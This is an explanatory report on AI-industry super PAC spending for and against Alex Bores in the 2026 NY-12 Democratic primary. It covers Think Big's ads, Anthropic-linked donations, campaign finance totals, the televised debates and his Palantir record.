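Bores expected the network to avoid the subject of AI, since polls showed that voters wanted it regulated. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he told Politico before the ads began. But the first ad was about AI. Think Big released it in early December 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act, and spent nearly $120,000 showing it on television and online. In the 42-second ad, set to ominous music, Think Big warned that the bill would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", stifle innovation and drive away jobs without making anyone safer.

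The same ad tried to link Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive serving a prison sentence for fraud. Bankman-Fried had been a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some of its members see advanced AI as a threat to humanity, and some had attended a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores co-hosted. The ad showed a headline about the fundraiser, then a picture of Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit. It offered no evidence that the two men had worked together. Think Big returned to the theme in printed material in March, according to Grigera Naón (2026).

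The second ad dropped AI regulation and attacked Bores over his time at Palantir, which had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On January 23, 2026, Think Big reported spending $326,000 on the 30-second spot, which accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". ICE raids and a fatal shooting by ICE agents in Minnesota were then leading the news, and most of the candidates in NY-12, including Bores, wanted to abolish the agency. "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," Vlasto told Politico.

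Bores says he never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and left the company because of it. His campaign sent Think Big a letter calling the ad "false and defamatory" and demanding that the group stop running it, and sent similar letters to television stations. The campaign also complained that Think Big had bought the airtime too late on Friday for stations to pull the ad over the weekend, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Vlasto responded by demanding that Bores disclose all his work and pay at Palantir.

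The ad also opened the network to a charge of hypocrisy, because Lonsdale, one of its first backers, had co-founded the company that the ad attacked Bores for working at. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican arm, not to Think Big. The filings are consistent with this, since nearly all of Think Big's money came through Leading the Future from the four largest donors. But the arms share leaders and a strategy, so few voters were likely to care which one Lonsdale had funded.

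In early February, the network posted another spot about Palantir, this time pointing out that the company's employees were donating to Bores.

### "Bought and sold"

After groups with ties to Anthropic began spending for Bores, Leading the Future started attacking him over their support. In late May, Vlasto told Nguyen (2026, *AI tried to bury this politician*) that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", its investors and the effective altruism movement, and that they were trying to "buy regulatory control of AI for themselves". By mid-June, the network was calling Bores the only candidate in the race who was "bought and paid for", and several of his opponents were making the same accusation.

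The Verge (2026) noted that the super PAC was, unusually, using a candidate to attack a donor's business rival. Companies more often use super PACs to help one candidate beat another.

The accusation turned Bores's strongest argument, that tech billionaires were trying to buy the seat, against him. Vlasto replied that anyone who backed Bores to take on billionaires should "do a quick Google search". Outside groups were spending heavily for Bores. But the legislature passed his bill in June 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action, and an Anthropic co-founder criticized the bill at the time, so the money can't explain why he wrote it. It might still have made him more sympathetic to Anthropic in Congress, which is a fair worry about any politician with large backers. Bores said the race was "one ideology versus another", not one company against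 another.

### Most of the money came in June

Think Big's spending is easy to follow in its FEC reports. It made three payments on March 2 totaling about $317,000, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The running totals in the table come from news reports, that tracker and the committee's filings. The first of those filings is the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from February 14.

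| Date | Total spent against Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | About $450,000 | City & State |
| February 14 | $1.22 million | Think Big |
| Late May | About $2.4 million | Nguyen |
| June 4 | $4.17 million | Transformer |
| June 10 | $6.47 million | Think Big |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | Brown and colleagues |
| Final | $8.16 million | Transformer |

Think Big spent about 70 percent of the total in roughly the last four weeks of the campaign. The early ads were cheap by comparison, and for months they probably reached more people through news coverage than through paid airtime. In June, the money went to television, cable, streaming and online ads. Think Big's June 10 filing lists one payment of $244,444 for cable and streaming ads against Bores. The itemized payments in the February and June filings all went to Lantern Production Consultants of Sparks, Nevada, so those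 filings do not show which stations or ad makers ultimately received the money.

Think Big spent nearly $2 million less against Bores than the $10 million the network had promised. Bores had cited the $10 million figure in the headline of his essay a week before the vote. He was the only candidate Think Big opposed in the 2026 elections, and it spent more than five times as much against him as it did on any candidate it supported.

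### The attack as publicity

Bores said from the start that the network was helping him. In November 2025, he thanked it for its "partnership" in raising the issue of AI regulation. At a workshop in Washington on the day the network named him as its target, he described his response to its leaders' announcement that they would spend millions to stop him from regulating AI: "I just basically forward that to my constituents." By June 2026, he was calling the spending "a credential".

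Bores had good reason to want the attention, since he was less well known than Schlossberg or Conway and lacked Lasher's support from the party establishment. His campaign bought its first ad in New York on May 11, five months after Think Big began advertising against him. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, told Nguyen that the campaign had expected to work hard to get voters interested in AI, but the network "started doing that work for us". Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist who has worked for Cuomo and Pete Buttigieg, called the exposure "a gift" to a candidate whom few people outside politics had heard of.

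The fundraising figures are harder to interpret. Bores entered the race in October 2025, and his campaign raised $2.2 million that year, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Politico found that in the last three months of the year, about $420,000 came from donors affiliated with AI safety groups and another $364,000 from employees of major AI companies. Together, these donations made up more than a third of the 2025 total. By June 4, 2026, Transformer had counted 21 contributions from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500, and 56 from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000.

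These donors had an obvious reason to support the author of the RAISE Act even if no super PAC had attacked him. The quarterly totals also combine money he raised before and after November 17, so they can't show how much the attack brought in. Nguyen reported that the campaign also cited its own polling, in which people who had heard attacks on Bores were more likely to support him. But campaigns choose which of their private polls to talk about, and this one came before most of the spending. Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google and Facebook, agreed that the network had "elevated him above the field". But he told Politico that the attention would still be a net loss if the network spent $2 million on ads against Bores and he lost, and Think Big had spent four times that amount by primary day.

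## The money spent for Bores, February to June 2026

The Public First network began spending to help Bores in February 2026. By primary day, it and other outside groups had spent roughly $19 million for him, more than twice what Think Big spent against him. Most of the money went through Jobs and Democracy PAC, which the network uses for Democratic races. Two smaller super PACs, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, relied on personal money from an Anthropic investor and an Anthropic employee. Guardrails Alliance, whose funders are unions and progressive groups, joined in mid-June with a much smaller sum.

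### Jobs and Democracy PAC

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the nonprofit Public First Action in 2025 to push for AI regulation and counter Leading the Future. They organized their network much like Leading the Future's. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with three affiliated super PACs: Public First, which works with both parties; Defending Our Values, for Republican races; and Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democratic races. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed.

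Jobs and Democracy started with a $450,000 purchase for Bores, which Bloomberg Government reported on February 19. By the end of March, it had spent only slightly more on him, just under $470,000, compared with about $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. By December 1, its reported spending for Bores had reached $15.03 million, about four-fifths of its total election spending, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. The next largest amount was the $1.62 million it spent on Foushee.

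The committee presented the spending as protection for a politician under attack. Its spokesperson told The New Republic on primary day that opposing super PACs wanted to end Bores's career in retaliation for the RAISE Act, and that candidates who favor AI guardrails "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress described the aim less warmly, telling Rogelberg that Public First wanted politicians to know it would support them if they led a push for regulation, and wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

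Carson had said that his side would win whether Bores or Lasher took the seat, so gaining a friendly vote in the House can't have been the main reason for spending $15 million. Molly White, the independent researcher who runs Citation Needed, made a similar point about both networks in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report from the day before the primary. She said that "one fairly junior congressperson" was unlikely to have much effect on AI law in the next couple of years, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. If so, Public First was spending money to counter Leading the Future's warning to those candidates.

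Jobs and Democracy PAC's FEC notices list what it bought but do not describe the ads. Its June 10 notice lists $212,520 for television, $209,269 for digital advertising and $36,000 for producing digital ads. All of the money went to Bryson Gillette, a firm in Santa Barbara, California.

### Where its money came from

Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, according to Transformer. About $15.4 million came from Public First Action and $4.05 million from the Public First super PAC. Individuals gave little directly to Jobs and Democracy. The largest individual gift was $100,000 from Jan Leike of Anthropic, and Todor Markov of Meta's Superintelligence Labs gave $50,000.

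The Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million from April through June, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

This is the clearest financial link between people at Anthropic and the pro-Bores campaign. Their money can't be traced to particular ads, because Jobs and Democracy pooled its funds and also supported other candidates. But the committee spent most of its money that quarter on Bores and had only about $1.3 million left at the end of June.

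The larger sum can be traced only as far as Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Axios noted in the spring that Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor.

### Anthropic's $20 million

Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action on February 12, a week before news of the first pro-Bores purchase. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy, and that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. The company said Public First Action would work with politicians of any party who wanted more transparency from AI developers, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. The group would also support a federal framework but oppose preempting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

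The February statement described the gift as support for public education and policy work. It mentioned no limit on using the money in elections, and some of the press treated it as election money. Bloomberg Government's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Semafor's headline, *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026), was wrong because the money went to a nonprofit.

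By late May, a month before the primary, Anthropic had said that its first gift to Public First Action could not be spent on election ads. On July 21, four weeks after Bores lost, it gave the group another $20 million and wrote that neither gift could be used "to influence the election of any candidate" at the federal, state or local level (Anthropic, 2026).

If Public First Action kept to this restriction, other donors paid for its transfers to Jobs and Democracy. It appears to have raised enough from them to cover the transfers. Carson said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. On June 30, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million in total, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given nothing beyond its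 first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

On those figures, about $60 million came from donors whose names are not public, and about $40 million of that had arrived by June 20. That is more than the roughly $15.4 million Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy through September, so Public First Action could have paid for the whole pro-Bores campaign without using Anthropic's gift. But the fundraising totals come from the group itself.

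Anthropic's money could also increase election spending despite the restriction. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can spend the gift on education and move up to $20 million of its own money to elections, so the gift makes more ads possible without paying for any directly. Outsiders can't tell whether Public First Action did anything like this, since it doesn't have to publish which donor's money paid for which activity.

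Anthropic gave corporate money to the nonprofit behind the main pro-Bores super PAC, though under a restriction that kept the money out of elections. OpenAI says it has never given to a super PAC, but its president and his wife gave $25 million directly to the super PAC that financed the campaign against Bores, 25 times what Anthropic's chief executive gave to Public First.

Anthropic said the policies it wanted were not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. Citation Needed reports that critics think those policies would help Anthropic's business. Both could be true, since a company that already publishes safety plans loses little if the law makes its competitors do the same, and export controls would hold back its Chinese rivals. Anthropic's support for the network isn't evidence that it chose NY-12 or directed the spending there.

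### Chris Larsen's super PAC

Chris Larsen, the co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, set up You Can Push Back. He gave all but $1,500 of the $3.52 million it had raised by May 31, according to the group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). A law firm gave the rest. Larsen also spent millions on state and local races in California in 2026.

He is an investor in Anthropic, but he said in a statement to the Associated Press that his decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples ..." who wanted regulation. Leading the Future had made the threats, not OpenAI itself.

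Some news reports said Larsen had spent $3.5 million, which is the amount he gave the super PAC. Others said nearly $2 million, which is the amount the super PAC had reported in independent expenditures, all made before May.

In May, You Can Push Back spent another $873,000 on operating costs. It paid $350,000 to Neri Group for "field program consulting", $250,000 to a consultant in Albany and $190,000 to another in New York City. It also paid $50,000 for managing a digital campaign. Trackers that count only independent expenditures leave out such payments, so they understate what the super PAC spent. It still had about $580,000 at the end of May.

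Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting pro-Bores content, and it found evidence suggesting that they were connected to the super PAC You Can Push Back, according to The Verge Today (2026). The super PAC declined to comment to Politico.

### Dream NYC

Dream NYC had raised only $402,510 by the end of March. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave $290,000 of it, and Dylan Mavrides, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, gave $100,000, according to Transformer's *Dream NYC*. Most of the rest was a $12,500 gift from a donor who listed no employer.

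By June 4, Dream NYC had spent $581,549, all of it for Bores. That was more than it had raised by March, so Ziegler's share of its early money does not show who paid for its later ads. These figures show no sign that Anthropic itself gave money to the group.

### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance, the newest of the pro-Bores groups, registered as a super PAC in May and launched its first ads in mid-June, after early voting had begun. It spent $250,000 on two videos, The American Prospect reported. Its funders include the American Federation of Teachers (the national parent of the city's main teachers' union), the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party, the progressive groups Movement Voter Project and UltraViolet Action, and current and former tech workers. It did not rely on AI companies, their investors or a billionaire for money.

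The group's videos were mainly about the money behind the ads attacking Bores. In one, the group told voters that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were trying to buy the seat. Adam Green, a board member of the group's nonprofit, said the aim was to turn Leading the Future's spending "from an asset to a liability", not to match it. Green's model was the Wisconsin Supreme Court race, where Green said Elon Musk's $30 million had motivated people to vote against Musk's side.

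Green also thought Anthropic was badly placed to make this argument because it "doesn't have clean hands". A super PAC that relies on one part of the AI industry cannot easily tell voters to reject AI money. Guardrails Alliance could make that argument, but by the time it started advertising, Anthropic's employees and a billionaire investor had already put millions into the race to support Bores.

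Shaunna Thomas, a co-founder of Guardrails Alliance, said the industry was treating Bores as "a defector" because he had left Palantir and then written rules for AI companies.

### What "Anthropic-linked" covers

Reporters and rival campaigns often described most of the pro-Bores money as "Anthropic-linked" or "Anthropic-backed", but the groups were connected to Anthropic in different ways. Jobs and Democracy received money from a nonprofit that Anthropic funds and from a super PAC that Anthropic's chief executive and employees gave to. Dream NYC at first depended on money from one Anthropic employee. You Can Push Back fits the label only because Larsen has invested in Anthropic.

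Many people with a stake in Anthropic's success paid to elect Bores, but it would be wrong to say that Anthropic spent $19 million on him. The Associated Press came close to saying this when it wrote that political groups "partly funded by Anthropic" had spent more than $10 million for Bores. Anthropic says its gift could not be used for that purpose. Leading the Future went further on primary day, telling The New Republic that Anthropic and its allies had spent $21 million through "5 dark-money super PACs". The term "dark-money" fits Jobs and Democracy, which got most of its money from a nonprofit with mostly secret donors, but not You Can Push Back, whose reports name Larsen.

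Writers have been just as imprecise about whether OpenAI funded the super PACs. Semafor called Leading the Future "Open AI-backed". *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance rules, listed OpenAI and Anthropic among donors that had together given over $180 million to the industry's super PACs and nonprofits. OpenAI denies giving to Leading the Future's super PACs or its nonprofit.

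Carson rejected the idea that his network was Anthropic's tool. "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out," he told the Associated Press, adding that both have wealthy supporters. He says the network raised $30 million before Anthropic's gift. That would support his claim, but voters have no way to check who gave the money.

### Employees' donations to the campaign

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. As of June 4, Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* listed 122 contributions from employees of five companies, totaling about $357,000. Slightly more than half of the money came from Anthropic employees. Google employees gave $73,800 in 30 contributions, while those at Microsoft and Meta gave $23,000 and $16,250 respectively.

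The average contribution from an Anthropic employee was about $3,300, close to the $3,500 limit for the primary. The tracker groups these personal gifts by the employer each donor lists, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

The rest came from OpenAI employees, so some of them supported a candidate their president was paying to defeat. But their 21 contributions are too few, for a company of that size, to show much about what most of its staff thought. Employees of all five companies together gave Bores's campaign about 2 percent as much as outside groups spent supporting him.

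### The last two weeks

By March 12, groups had reported spending $2.55 million in AI money on the race, of which $602,208 was for Bores, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By June 4, the total had reached $9.67 million, including $5.50 million for Bores. The final total was about $27 million, so groups reported almost two-thirds of the money after June 4, 19 days before the primary.

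As of June 10, the two sides had reported about equal spending. Jobs and Democracy had reported $3.94 million for Bores, and adding the June 4 figures for You Can Push Back and Dream NYC brings the total to $6.42 million. Think Big had reported $6.47 million against him. Nearly all of the pro-Bores side's final advantage of about $11 million therefore appeared in reports after June 10. Many early voters would have seen few of the late ads before casting their ballots.

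The surge may have been slightly less sudden than it appears in the reports. On July 1, the FEC asked Jobs and Democracy PAC about the timing of its 48-hour reports for April 1 to June 3. The committee's treasurer, Jorge Badillo, acknowledged the concern in its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026) and said the committee had strengthened its procedures. Some of the money reported in June may therefore have paid for ads that ran earlier. But even the lowest later count for the PAC is more than $9 million above its June 10 total, and the late reports the FEC asked about covered spending before June 4.

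### Why the published totals differ

News organizations and trackers published very different totals for the race, sometimes within days of each other. The totals in the table all exclude Michael Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | $9.67 million | $5.50 million for Bores from three super PACs, $4.17 million against from Think Big | Transformer |
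| June 17 | More than $10 million for, $7.6 million against | Groups described as partly funded by Anthropic, and Think Big; Larsen's $3.5 million is extra | Newsday |
| June 22 | More than $15 million | Both sides, groups linked to Anthropic or OpenAI | Michigan Public |
| June 23 | $10 million for, over $7 million against | Public First and Leading the Future networks only | The New Republic |
| June 23 | $21 million for | Leading the Future's own count of five groups | The New Republic |
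| June 26 | $27 million | About $19 million for and $8 million against, all AI super PACs | Rogelberg |
| July 9 | $15.6 million | Public First network's support for all Democrats, including Bores | Citation Needed |
| December 1 | $15.03 million for | Jobs and Democracy alone | Transformer |

The totals from June 17 to 23 differ from the $27 million mainly because money was arriving so quickly that filings even a few days old would have missed millions of dollars. The totals also depend on which groups are counted. The Associated Press put Public First's own spending at just over $6 million on June 17, so about $4 million of the AP's pro-Bores figure must have come from other groups.

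Donations were disclosed even later. On July 9, more than two weeks after the primary, Citation Needed counted $20.8 million in spending by the Public First super PACs but only $9.2 million in donations to them. The gap existed because their second-quarter reports, which would list the rest of the donations, were not due until July 15.

The different figures for Jobs and Democracy alone are harder to explain. Subtracting Foushee's $1.62 million from Citation Needed's total for all Democrats leaves at most $14 million for Bores, and other counts put the spending on him at about $13.1 million. Transformer's December figure is almost $2 million higher than that. Late or corrected reports probably account for much of the difference, since Transformer's tracker updates as new filings arrive.

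Some of the difference could also be an accounting error. Badillo told the FEC in a letter that the filing software had left a refunded digital ad purchase on the committee's list of independent expenditures, while the refund appeared elsewhere in the report. The list's total therefore includes money the committee got back. The letter did not give the amount.

The $19 million reported in June may have included the lower figure for Jobs and Democracy. If it did, and the December figure is right, groups spent about $21 million for Bores, and the AI money in the race totaled about $29 million. These totals leave out the consulting and field work that You Can Push Back recorded as operating costs.

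## What voters heard from the candidates, April to June 2026

Much of what NY-12 voters heard about Bores in the spring of 2026 came from super PACs. On May 7, the New York Editorial Board, a panel of local journalists, interviewed him (*Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress*, 2026). Nicole Gelinas, a journalist who lives in the district, told him that she got several text messages a day, and a flyer most days, "telling me what a terrible person you are". She said that people who weren't paying attention to the race had heard nothing else. Bores replied that he was a voter in the district and got the messages too.

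At a forum on April 15, the four best-known candidates were "generally agreeable", according to West Side Spirit. By June, Lasher and Schlossberg were attacking Bores in televised debates, mostly over who was paying to elect him.

### Bores's case for himself

Bores had detailed positions on housing, Israel and much else, but he ran mainly on AI. He published a 43-point AI framework for Congress. He wanted one national standard on most questions, though he thought states should usually be free to pass stronger rules. He told the panel that the RAISE Act was the strongest AI safety law in the country and that he was "embarrassed by that fact on behalf of the country", because it didn't go far enough.

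He presented this as the moderate position. He said, without citing a source, that about 10 percent of Americans want to pretend AI doesn't exist, another 10 percent want to "let it rip", and the remaining 80 percent see both benefits and harms and want a say. He also said he used AI all the time and hoped it would lead to treatments for autoimmune diseases such as multiple sclerosis, which his mother has.

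Bores was less moderate when Ben Smith, another of the journalists, asked how likely AI was to cause an apocalypse. He wouldn't give his own number, but he said the risk was high enough to measure in whole percentage points. He said the median AI researcher put the risk of human extinction at 10 percent, and agreed that this was reasonable. Leading the Future had been calling him part of a "doomer" ecosystem for months, and this answer gave the label some basis. But Bores also said he disagreed with some of the calculations in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

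On jobs, he admitted that nobody had a full answer, and he said anyone who claimed to have solved the problem of drivers losing work to driverless taxis was lying. He thought the taxis weren't ready for New York but would come eventually. He mentioned the idea of requiring taxi medallions, the city's permits to operate a cab, for another generation, so that drivers who had put their life savings into them would not lose everything at once.

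Under Bores's plan for data centers, AI developers would have to run them largely on renewable energy, pay for their own connections to the grid and pay extra to upgrade the rest of it. In return, the federal government would give them priority for permits and grid connections over competitors that refused. Bores said this had to be a federal policy because companies could play states off against each other. In Albany, he also co-sponsored a one-year moratorium on new data centers, which the legislature passed on June 4.

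Bores also complained to the panel that Leading the Future's donors had made the race a test of "whether anyone can stand up and try to regulate AI at all", and that it had not been one when he entered. He was partly right, since the network turned a local primary into a national fight by promising to spend millions against him. But he had talked about technology's effect on democracy when he entered the race in October 2025, and he told the panel that AI was one of his main reasons for leaving Albany.

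Bores also used the fight to his advantage. His campaign website displayed a New York Times headline calling him a candidate "Feared by the Tech Oligarchs" (Nichols, 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*). On April 21, The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026) opened with part of an attack ad against him, then gave him a national audience for his reply. Several of the donors behind the ads, including Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen, were also major Trump donors. This helped Bores because every candidate in the race was promising to fight Trump, and he could say he was the only one these donors were spending millions to stop.

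When the panel asked how he differed from Lasher apart from AI, Bores said he was more effective. He had passed 32 bills in the Assembly and Lasher had passed seven. Bores had served two years longer, but he had still passed roughly ten bills a year to Lasher's five. He also said that 12 of the 14 Assembly members who had endorsed a candidate in the race had chosen him.

### The June 4 debate

The first televised debate, on the local channel PIX11, opened with a question about protecting jobs in the age of AI. Lasher brought up Bores's backers within 30 seconds, according to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026). He said he was the one candidate there "not backed by any of the big AI companies", and the one who had stood up to Big Tech for more than a decade.

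Neither claim was quite right. Schlossberg and George Conway were also on the stage, and the AI super PACs were not backing them either. Lasher had worked at Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs, which weakened his claim to be a longtime opponent of Big Tech. His claim to have consistently supported AI regulation was stronger, since he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

Lasher then accused Bores of telling voters "half the story". He said Bores talked about the AI company spending millions to defeat him, but not about Anthropic, which was "spending a million dollars to elect him", or the crypto billionaire (Chris Larsen) spending $3.5 million. The figure for Anthropic was wrong. Jobs and Democracy PAC had by then reported spending about $3 million to support Bores, and none of it was supposed to come from Anthropic's restricted gift. Lasher was equally imprecise when he blamed OpenAI itself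 for the ads against Bores.

Schlossberg made a similar attack. He said the most important question was whether regulators were "disinterested" or "in the pocket of the AI industry", and he called Bores's proposals "a dream come true" for tech companies because they would leave the companies too much control. The final RAISE Act partly supports this criticism, since it lets developers write their own safety plans. But the bill Bores first got through the legislature also had the release ban that Hochul later removed.

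Bores answered, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" and said that "the Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party". This was a weak answer, since people with a stake in Anthropic really were paying to elect him. He gave a better answer in May, when he told the journalists' panel that other groups had come in to "equalize" the spending after Leading the Future promised to spend $10 million against him. He also said at the debate that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won.

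During a debate, the station cut to commercials before Bores could respond to another attack. Izaguirre (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*, that three of the five ads in the break were about him. In the first, Think Big said corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as the super PAC designed to destroy Alex Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class. When the debate resumed, Bores told viewers they could now see he was nothing like the man in the texts, mailers and TV ads.

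The candidates agreed on most other subjects. All four wanted to ban members of Congress from trading stocks and to end contracts for private immigration prisons. Conway, who thought none of their policies mattered while Trump was in office, called the evening a "triangular firing squad".

The moderators also asked the candidates when they had last used AI, according to City & State (2026). Bores said he had used it that day to prepare for the debate, Lasher within the past week for research, and Conway in the taxi on the way there. Schlossberg said he had put Bores's AI proposal into an AI tool to see whether AI had written it. Bores had told the journalists' panel that he canceled ChatGPT when OpenAI hired Chris Lehane and now paid for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

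After the debate, Lasher told reporters that Bores was doing "a very good job perpetrating a fraud on the voters". City & State saw a risk for Lasher and Schlossberg in attacking Bores, because viewers might conclude that both men feared him most. But the attacks undercut his claim to be the candidate who would stand up to the tech industry.

### The June 9 debate

Five days later, and four days before early voting began, the candidates debated again, this time at Baruch College in an event hosted by NY1 and the public radio station WNYC. PoliticsNY's *NY-12 candidates split on Israel, clash over billionaire bucks in latest debate* (2026) reported that Bores again faced "the most sustained attacks". Lasher now focused more on Bores's career, telling him, "I chose public service. You chose Palantir," according to Goldiner's *NY's 12th District candidates Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg spar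 over AI* in the New York Daily News.

Bores replied that he had been "leading the fight in regulating this technology" while Congress was missing its chance. He argued that his experience inside tech companies enabled him to regulate them and made them afraid of him.

Lasher raised crypto again. In the first debate, he had cited a pro-crypto group's "A" rating of Bores as further proof that the industry expected favors. Bores said he had worked with the state attorney general, Letitia James, on stricter crypto rules. He accused Lasher's consultants of inventing the attack to distract voters from his own fight with the tech industry.

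Schlossberg was harder on both front-runners, saying the outside money supporting Lasher and Bores created a risk of corruption. Newsday quoted him describing Bores's position at one of the debates: "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Nina Schwalbe, who had been left out of the PIX11 debate, asked the other candidates to stop spending money on mailers, though much of that money came from outside groups and was not under the candidates' control.

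The candidates split clearly on one policy, the Block the Bombs Act, which would stop the president from sending offensive weapons to Israel. Schlossberg and Schwalbe supported it, while Lasher, Bores and Conway opposed it. A voter who cared most about that issue therefore could not use it to choose between Lasher and Bores.

Lasher also told Schlossberg, "somewhat sheepishly", that he himself was on the stage because of nearly two decades in public service. Schlossberg took this as a dig at his family and told Lasher never to use the Kennedy name against him again.

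### What Bores did at Palantir

Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014, at age 24, and left in March 2019. By then he was one of a few people leading the company's work for the federal government, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026). He told the journalists' panel that he had helped the Justice Department shut down "pill mills" feeding the opioid epidemic and recover $20 billion from banks over the financial crisis. He also worked with the Department of Veterans Affairs on hospital staffing and with the Centers for Disease Control on tracking epidemics.

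Bores says he never worked on Palantir's ICE contract, objected to it inside the company and quit because of it. In 2022, he said he left "when they made the decision to renew" without the safeguards he had recommended.

The dates make this harder to assess. Palantir was already working for ICE when Bores arrived. Early in Trump's first term, the company said it worked only with the part of ICE that investigates crimes such as trafficking, not the part that carries out deportations. In 2017, The Intercept reported that deportation officers were using Palantir's system too, and people inside and outside the company began calling on it to drop the contract. Bores stayed for about two more years, and ICE renewed the contract in August 2019, five months after he left.

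Alyssa Cass, the Bores campaign's spokesperson, said Bores had expected the renewal and made plans to leave once it was clear that Palantir would not keep its software out of deportations. She said he gave up an offer of stock options and refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement. She also said he had turned down a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he was working on. But the only objections inside the company that he described to City & State were conversations with colleagues, and he had another job lined up before he left. His explanation fits the dates if Palantir had effectively decided to renew by early 2019, but the public evidence doesn't show when it decided.

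In February, a second dispute arose over Bores's departure from Palantir. Bloomberg's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) noted that quitting over ICE was a key part of his message and reported conflicting accounts of how he came to leave. Bores disputed that reporting. The article also covered a claim about sexual comments, as its headline indicates. The claim's existence doesn't show that it was true or had anything to do with his leaving.

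Lasher's criticism didn't depend on either dispute. In January, his campaign said that Bores had spent years "selling Palantir products to the first Trump administration" after news of ICE's abuses was widespread, according to City & State (2026). Bores led federal work at the company for part of that time, so the description is fair, even if he never worked on the ICE contract. Think Big's ad went further and accused him of building and selling technology for ICE itself, which he denies and no public evidence supports.

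Two current and three former Palantir employees called the campaign against Bores opportunistic in interviews with Fast Company, which Nichols cites. Some said the ads misrepresented his record, and others said Palantir's work with ICE had changed since he left. By Bores's own count, Palantir employees gave him $15,200 on the first day of his campaign, just over 1 percent of what he raised that day.

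By 2026 Bores was harsh about his former employer. He told the journalists' panel that its leaders had sided with "a fascist regime" and that its current work was bad for America. He wanted everyone involved in illegal acts by ICE investigated, but said he wouldn't single out one company's federal contracts.

### Lasher's endorsements

Lasher had the endorsements that usually matter in a Manhattan primary. Besides Nadler and Hochul, New York Evening Mail listed City Comptroller Mark Levine, Manhattan Borough President Brad Hoylman-Sigal, City Council member Gale Brewer and former comptroller Scott Stringer as supporters. Several local Democratic clubs, including West Side Democrats and Village Independent Democrats, also endorsed him. The clubs are small groups of party activists who canvass their neighbors and hand out literature, which can help a lot when most candidates hold similar views.

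His Assembly district covers much of the Upper West Side and all of Morningside Heights (Saltonstall, 2026, *An Interview With the UWS Elected Official Running to Represent the UWS*). Before the vote, Goldiner wrote that some analysts expected this to decide the race, because the West Side usually casts more votes than the East Side.

Bores tried to turn Nadler's support for Lasher into an argument for change without criticizing Nadler. He told the journalists' panel that Nadler had done "a fantastic job" but that the race was about what came next. He was blunter in his interview with Nichols, calling his campaign a chance to beat "the machines, both artificial and political".

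### Michael Bloomberg's $10 million

Michael Bloomberg, Lasher's former boss at City Hall, endorsed him on March 12 and praised his proven experience in government, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 Congress primary* (2026). The next day, Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race* (2026) cited a New York Times report that Bloomberg planned to put about $5 million into a new super PAC supporting Lasher.

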